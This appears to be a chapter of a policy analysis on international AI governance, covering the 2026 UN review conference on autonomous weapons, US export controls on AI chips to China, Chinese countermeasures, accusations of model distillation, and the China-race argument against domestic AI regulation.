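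For years the states also disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. It then defined such a weapon as one that nobody can stop after launch, that kills indiscriminately and that teaches itself behaviour its makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China was offering to give up very little.

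Most governments want binding rules, as votes in the UN General Assembly show. The Assembly decides by majority, and its resolutions on weapons are not binding. The first on this subject passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour. A year later, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against another, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against and China abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

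### What the experts agreed in September

In 2023 the parties told the expert group to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. This allowed the group to draft the contents of a treaty without agreeing that the result would be one. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026.

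The text includes an agreed description of an autonomous weapon, which the American delegate said the group had long been unable to reach. Her remarks, and those of other delegates quoted below from the following week, come from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Some states still rely on a statement by the group's chairman about how to read the description. But after September, the lack of a definition was no longer a good reason to delay negotiations.

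The states that wanted strict rules lost several safeguards in the final agreement. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, an IANS report citing The Washington Post, says American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed the requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable, a clause on ethics, and another under which people would have reviewed targets picked by AI before an attack. The final version also omits traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system reached a decision. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a human must authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The text still requires human judgement and control, but Russia's delegate said each state should decide for itself what form that control takes.

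### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed completing negotiations on a binding treaty within a year. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported binding rules and had set a 2026 deadline. According to an NPR report cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, the United States offered non-binding guidelines and wanted five years to write them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree whole treaties in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

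Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. No other state backed Russia. Delegates had to hold much of the week's discussion informally behind closed doors, and on Thursday Russia demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. On Friday evening the conference had to move to a smaller room, where the talks continued until nearly five in the morning.

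Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that a late draft seen by the news agency AFP would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol" that mostly wrote down how existing law applies to these weapons. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Under the final mandate, states are to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus by 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding.

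The 2021 conference had already used the word "elaborate" when it told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In five years the parties moved from elaborating possible measures to elaborating an instrument, which is progress, though slow. The word "negotiate" would have made less difference than the fight over it suggests, because any state could still have blocked the treaty at the end.

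### Who stopped the stronger text

Accounts differ on who obstructed the talks. An unnamed diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed in bad faith, while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the binding approach.

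These accounts are compatible. Russia seems to have been the only state that wrecked the procedure, but other states didn't want binding rules either. When every state has a veto, one determined objector can block an agreement without the others having to use theirs. Nobody outside the room can tell whether the United States would have blocked the late draft if Russia had accepted it.

The table compares what delegates said in September with what reporters wrote about their governments in November.

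| State | In September | In November |
|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | No new restrictions; the group should remain a place for discussion | Delayed the talks and opposed binding rules |
| **United States** | More years of expert work | Non-binding guidelines over five years |
| **Israel** | Ready for more discussion | Opposed binding rules |
| **China** | Any next step that all can accept | Open to a new protocol |
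| **France** | Would accept a mandate to negotiate | A mix of binding and non-binding rules |
| **Germany** | A "meaningful instrument", of unstated form | Reports conflict |
| **Britain** | A next step with broad support | A non-binding agreement |

The Guardian listed France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the developers of AI weapons that opposed a binding law. NPR counted France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for one. France's position was mixed, which probably explains why reporters put it on different sides, but Germany's is harder to classify.

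Ukraine was also open to a protocol, according to The Guardian, although it was at war with Russia, which led the opposition. China's openness is harder to interpret. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, told reporters that Beijing maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China risked little by sounding willing while Russia opposed the protocol, and China had abstained in the committee vote a month earlier.

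### The argument that existing law is enough

Russia's main argument is that humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight, already covers these weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers, take precautions to protect civilians and avoid harming them out of proportion to the military gain. These duties apply whatever weapon an army uses. If a weapon can't tell a school bus from a troop carrier, using it among civilians is already illegal without a new treaty. Russia's delegate added that autonomy could reduce the harm war does. He may be right in some cases, since a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and a guided weapon may need less explosive to destroy its target.

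India's delegate warned that rules might stigmatise new technology and hold back its peaceful uses. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies. The US argument for delay is better than Russia's, because a court or a commander would struggle to say how "predictable" a learning system has to be.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, answers that engineers can't work out what to build from general principles. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. The law requires commanders to weigh the likely civilian harm of an attack, which is hard if they don't know where or when the attack will happen. States have also added specific rules to general ones before. They banned blinding lasers in 1995 even though armies already had a duty to avoid needless suffering.

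The deletions in September weaken the claim that existing law is enough. Brazil's delegate complained that the final text does not recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects an army cannot anticipate or limit. A government that accepts this prohibition should lose little by writing it down. If the Americans and Russians thought the wording too vague, they could have proposed something more precise, but according to the reports they mostly deleted text.

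### Autonomy that nobody can see

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't count how many drones are autonomous, because the same drone might wait for its pilot to approve a target or choose one itself, and the difference can be a software setting. Even after a strike, public information often can't show how far humans were involved, according to Anews. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says armies have already tested or deployed fully autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine, while experts told the news agency DPA that there is no evidence of their use.

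To tell whether a weapon is autonomous, an inspector would have to examine its targeting software, and doing so would also show an enemy how to fool it. The owner could then install different software the day after the inspector left. In Coe and Vaynman's model of inspection, the chance of catching a cheat, τ, matters only while a secret effort to cheat is still under way. If a state can make its weapons autonomous in a day, the chance that such an effort succeeds at once, λ, is close to 1. The condition for keeping a promise then reduces to S ≥ G − k, where S is the benefit of complying and G − k is the net gain from cheating. Because τ is no longer in the condition, better inspection makes no difference to whether the treaty holds.

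The gain from cheating may be small, however. If both sides have the same kind of drones, the victim can change its own settings almost as fast as the cheater did. The victim would be at some disadvantage, because the cheater would have more practice and better data, but it would not have lost the war. The difficulty of checking is therefore a weaker reason to refuse this treaty than it was to refuse the ban on atomic bombs.

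The convention has never depended on inspection. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and governments signed it because they could do without the weapon and expected shame or retaliation to deter most cheating. In September neither the Russian nor the American delegate asked for a way to check on the other or offered to accept limits if the other did.

### What the armies are building

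The war in Ukraine has given states more to lose by limiting autonomous weapons. Each side jams the radio links between the other's drones and their pilots. A drone that can finish an attack by itself still works when its link is cut, and one operator can send out several at once. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each by hand, though manufacturers expect a person to keep deciding whether to strike. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Later that year, Russia created a separate branch of its forces for uncrewed systems.

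The United States is arming partly against China. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and said openly it wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large robot submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. A year later, in the same month American diplomats were cutting down the Geneva text, Washington announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon was also rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump had ordered updated in June. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force.

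Some of the most important military AI isn't an autonomous weapon. According to IANS, The Washington Post reported that an Anthropic chatbot helped American forces identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. If a person approved each strike, these attacks fall outside the definition, even if that person had very little time to think. The deleted clause on reviewing targets might have covered them.

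### Voluntary rules

Governments that couldn't agree on a treaty have tried non-binding promises instead. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI, under which states promise to test their systems, review whether new weapons are lawful and keep the ability to switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not.

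In the same month, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. China and the United States both backed a general call to action at the first, in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more specific document. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

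The main change between 2024, when the United States signed at Seoul, and 2026, when it refused to sign, was that Trump had replaced Biden. China had not suddenly become more threatening. Fear of cheating doesn't explain the refusal either, since a country that signs a document like this can stop keeping its promise if it finds that a rival has broken it. The United States also supported the General Assembly's resolution in 2023 but opposed it in 2026. An administration that dislikes international AI rules in general would probably have voted against this one even without a Chinese threat, though its fear of losing to China is part of why it dislikes them. Its diplomats did tell the November conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of weapons that week, so Washington doesn't reject the idea itself.

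### Whether distrust explains the result

Russia is the clearest case of a state that wanted no limit. Its delegate said in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the weapons already had big advantages. A drone that works under jamming is useful to Russia whether or not Ukraine has one too, so Russia would have reason to build it even if it trusted Ukraine to keep a promise of restraint. But Ukraine faces the same jamming and was open to a protocol, so military usefulness alone doesn't decide a government's position. Ukraine may have expected to keep a human in charge anyway, or may have thought that rules would restrain Russia more.

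The majority left Geneva without a mandate for a treaty because the talks required consensus. Even a majority vote couldn't have bound the United States and Russia. States that want a ban can write one elsewhere, as they did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the major military powers can stay out. Singapore's delegate warned in September that a treaty without the countries that have the technology would hardly be effective. South Africa wanted negotiations but advised against moving them to another forum.

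Distrust probably matters more to countries that would accept a limit if their enemies did. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible restrictions but didn't want to put themselves at a disadvantage against their adversaries. Distrust can also lead countries to abandon a limit they have already accepted, as it did with the landmine treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had kept the ban for more than ten years while neighbouring Russia stayed outside it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they decided keeping it was too risky, and all five withdrew in 2025 and 2026.

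## American export controls on AI chips

A state that doubts its rival would keep an agreement can instead try to restrict the rival's access to the technology it needs. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls don't require China's agreement or inspections of Chinese laboratories. But because China never accepted them, it has strong reason to evade them, and the United States has changed how strict they are several times.

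### Why chips can be controlled

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of those on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the best ones. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. ASML has never delivered one to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld a licence. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to use older machines that print each layer in several passes, which is slower and produces more defective chips.

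The United States can extend its export controls to foreign companies because they depend on its technology. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, it claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment. A manufacturer that ignores the rules risks losing tools it can't replace. Washington still needs its allies' cooperation, since a Japanese or Dutch machine could replace an American one. In October 2023 it extended its limits on equipment exports, apparently to match new Japanese and Dutch limits, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

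### How the rules measure a chip

Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, for any chip above certain thresholds. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

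The rules of 7 October 2022 restricted chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, with slower links but almost the same processing power. In October 2023, BIS replaced the link-speed test with a test of performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area), as Mondaq explains. The new test stops sellers from offering several small, dense chips in place of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits. It is weak at training but has fast memory, which makes it good at running finished models.

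These figures come from the makers' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP, about | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia A100** | 5,000 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| **Nvidia H800** | 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| **Nvidia H20** | 2,400 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| **Nvidia H200** | 15,800 | Licences possible since January 2026 |
| **AMD MI325X** | 20,900 | Licences possible since January 2026 |

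Separate limits on equipment are meant to stop China from making the chips it can't buy. BIS added to them on 2 December 2024 in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*. The new rules covered 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Seeks to Further Strengthen Export Controls Targeting China’s Advanced Semiconductor Industry*.

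The controls also had a gap at TSMC itself. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain more than two million processor dies from TSMC. In January 2025, BIS had already tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

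### Sales that stopped and started

Joe Biden's administration published its last and broadest plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the rule gave close allies almost free access to chips, denied access to arms-embargoed countries, and set national caps for a middle group. In May 2025, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

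Trump's policy on the H20 changed twice in four months. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

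On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and required BIS to judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP, just above AMD's MI325X. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half its sales to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples of each shipment. BIS still presumed refusal for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a Chinese company could more easily get an H200 licence for Shanghai than for Malaysia.

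By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a congressional report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

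Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is only part of the explanation, since Nvidia and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without interested buyers. Beijing was also restricting imports to help its own chipmakers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. If those sales included all 600,000 chips, each sold for at most $4,000, a fraction of the usual price, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or one of the figures is wrong. By 17 November,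 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China and had not explained why.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. The October 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly cover renting out computing time, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres multiplied in South-East Asia. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025) that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, much of it to serve Chinese companies. Meta had roughly that much capacity worldwide at the start of 2024.

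BIS restricted this practice in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of compute. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company.

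"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H200s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP, to train its V3 model in 2024. A company renting 750 such chips could repeat that run in about five months without a licence, though it could not come close to today's largest runs. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of twenty unconnected sites. Chips spread out this way would be of little use for training one big model but could run many copies of a finished one.

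BIS exempted the systems that recommend videos and products. The same chips can train a language model, so someone has to check what they are being used for. BIS has left this dual-use problem to private data-centre owners in Malaysia, who have to know what their tenants are running.

BIS also claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this. Foreign companies that followed the old advice can reasonably wonder how long the new advice will last.

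The American government was divided over the controls. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The week before, Bessent had blamed the Commerce Department for "leakage" of chips to China, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

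### Beijing's countermeasures

China controls materials that the American chip and weapons industries need. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the latest chip controls. In April 2025, during the dispute over Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

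China's rules of 9 October 2025 went much further. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, foreign companies would need Beijing's approval to export certain goods made outside China, including parts for chips and AI, if they contained even traces of Chinese rare earths. The requirement closely resembled the American claim over foreign goods made with American tools. When the United States restricted rented compute a year later, China's foreign ministry called it "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, a description that fits both countries' rules.

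In November 2025 the two governments made a deal. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by a listed one. China suspended its October controls for a year, according to the law firm Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). It also suspended its ban on the three metals. Its April licensing system stayed in force, according to the think tank FDD (2025).

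The truce has survived the new American rule so far. On 17 November 2026 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later it extended its suspension of the metals ban, but only until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's export-control regime remained in place, including a ban on sales to American military users.

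Two governments that distrust each other could make this deal because it requires very little trust. Each can see at once whether goods are arriving, and each can restore its own controls within days if they stop. A limit on AI development would lack both advantages, since a breach could stay hidden for months and restoring the old rules would not erase what the violator had learned.

### The distillation dispute

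Chip controls do not stop a rival from learning from models trained on those chips. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own large models to make cheaper versions, but they can also do it with a competitor's model without permission. The new model acquires some of the original's skills with much less compute.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected this as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies and said that China takes intellectual property seriously. DeepSeek had answered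 an earlier version of the charge in its 2025 paper in *Nature*, saying that the web pages it used to train V3 contained answers written by OpenAI's models but that it had not included them deliberately.

The accusation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much the Chinese models owe to copying. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, whose models had worried Washington most. Anthropic also campaigns for stricter chip controls, and presented the copying as a reason for them. But if distillation is very effective, it also weakens the case for the controls, because a country with fewer chips can then follow the leader using fewer resources, though it could not overtake the leader this way.

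### How far the controls have slowed China

Nobody has a reliable count of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China 15 per cent. Its data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reason to hide what they own.

Estimates of China's own AI chip production also vary. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei was nevertheless falling further behind Nvidia. He estimated that the total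 computing power of Huawei's output was 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and expected it to fall to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster.

Huawei's best chip of 2025 had about four-fifths of an H200's processing power. If Kessler's figure is right, the chips his bureau had approved by May 2026 had more than five times the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei could make in 2025.

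Smuggling is even harder to measure. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is close to Kessler's estimate of Huawei's total production in 2025.

Analysts disagree about how the controls have affected Chinese AI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In a paper on its V3.2 model in late 2025, DeepSeek said the model's world knowledge was behind that of its leading rivals because it had been trained with less compute. McGuire takes the chip shortage as evidence that the controls work. The think tank ITIF argued in *Backfire* (2025) that the controls had instead helped Huawei by pushing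 it to innovate while American suppliers lost sales.

A rough calculation suggests they may both be partly right. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about four and a half times a year. If China has a fifth of America's compute, as Epoch's figures imply, and its largest runs are proportionally smaller, it should be about 13 months behind on scale alone, but Epoch measured an average lag of seven months. Efficient methods, rented chips, smuggling and distillation could each account for some of the difference, as could a Chinese decision to put more of its compute into a few big runs. So the controls have probably slowed China's progress, but by less than the difference in chips would suggest. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

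### A wider lead, or proof of containment

Supporters want the controls to widen America's lead in AI because, like Aschenbrenner, they expect this to provide more time for safety work and more leverage over China. The controls also suit a government that thinks inspections would fail, because officials can monitor a few factories in Taiwan much more easily than every laboratory in China.

Washington has not used the controls to bargain over AI safety, which weakens the argument that they provide leverage. In November 2025 it suspended the Affiliates Rule to get rare earths. A month later it offered the H200 in return for a share of the revenue, without asking China to limit anything. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the chip policy would not change. A future president could still offer chips for restraint, but after so many reversals Beijing would have to ask how long the offer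 would last.

Critics say the controls confirm what Beijing already fears, and they can point to American officials' own words. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The rules of December 2024 aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. An official in Beijing could reasonably call this containment. Washington may see the same measures as purely defensive, as states in a security dilemma usually see their own actions.

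The claim that controls drive China towards self-reliance is harder to judge. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have wanted its own chips anyway. But Chinese AI companies mostly preferred Nvidia's until they could no longer count on getting them. Beijing has been reluctant to allow imports of Nvidia's H200, which supporters of the controls can cite as evidence that China will pursue independence even when America offers it chips. Critics can reply that China learned from three years of controls not to depend on such offers.

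Chinese self-reliance in chips would also make a future agreement harder to verify. As long as China buys its chips from Nvidia, outsiders can estimate from sales records how many it has, and a treaty could use those records. Huawei's chips leave no such record abroad, and companies with smuggled chips will hide them from any inspector. Selling China more chips would make its compute easier to count but would also give it more compute, which supporters of the controls consider the greater danger.

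## The foreign rival as an argument against rules at home

Export controls are meant to slow the rival down, but a government can also try to protect its lead by not slowing its own companies. In Washington, this has become the standard argument against regulating AI. The argument is that safety rules slow American developers while China has no such rules and won't adopt any, so American rules give China the lead. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made this argument in a post in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model. He wrote that Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many such statements, including this one. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the argument fails even on its own terms.

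### What has to be true

The argument depends on four premises:

1. The rule would slow developers by a noticeable amount.
2. The rival has no comparable rule and would not adopt one in return.
3. The delay is long enough to change who leads, and the lead lasts long enough to matter.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a disaster by r and raises the chance of losing the race by q. If a disaster does harm D and losing does harm L, the argument against the rule succeeds only when qL > rD. Someone who thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as losing should accept a rule that cuts the risk of disaster by one percentage point, unless it raises the risk of losing by more than two points. Both q and r differ from rule to rule. A duty to report accidents delays a developer far less than a six-month wait for a licence, so the argument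 can't settle whether to regulate AI in general.

Abiri mainly attacks the third premise. On a popular website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. He argues that if leads vanish this fast, a country gains very little by giving up safety for speed. This argument is incomplete, because although being first may be worth less in a close race, a short delay is also more likely to decide who is first.

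### The argument in Washington

Biden's order had mostly required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Six months later he introduced the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House wrote in the plan that America needed a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep its lead, Construction Dive reported. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the plan would steer federal AI money away from states with restrictive AI rules. But the White House evidently didn't think every rule would threaten that lead, since the plan would also make federally funded scientists buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

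State legislatures had been writing AI rules because Congress had not done so. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the most powerful models before release. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, citing other reasons, and signed a milder law the next year.

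In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters again cited China. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them, according to Lautier in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. A reasonable argument for a single law, unrelated to China, is that complying with fifty sets of rules costs more than complying with one. But the House had voted to remove the state rules without replacing them.

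By late 2026 Trump sounded more flexible. In an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast on 8 November, he said he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He added that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump replied that whatever Xi says is law there. He had already told FOX News that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*.

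Trump's argument is weaker if he is right about Xi's power. A leader with that much power could match an American rule within days if he wanted to, while Congress might take years to pass one. The absence of a Chinese rule today is therefore poor evidence that China could not adopt one in return. Americans would still find it hard to check that Chinese companies were obeying it.

On 29 September Trump had also signed a one-page set of voluntary rules, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. Both report to a committee of the company's board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports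 that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that each company chooses its own auditor and that the accord sets no common method of testing. A company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, but it sets no date for doing so.

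The six companies accepted all this without any matching promise from Chinese companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump was rejecting calls to cooperate with Beijing at the time. Perhaps the companies think audits barely slow them down, in which case the first premise fails for a law that requires audits. They may instead expect the audits to be superficial.

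### A company's version

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It offered published safety plans and regular risk reports in place of the pledge.

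The change fits the race models described earlier, in which a competitor takes only the precautions its lead allows. But Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, are American, so a federal law could make all three pause together. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is therefore a good reason for American regulation. Such a law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but they lag by seven months on average, so they wouldn't overtake anyone during a pause of a few weeks.

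AI companies say they can't stop alone because their competitors won't, and the government, because of its rivalry with China, won't stop them all. Abiri reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand America's power to adversaries. By September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

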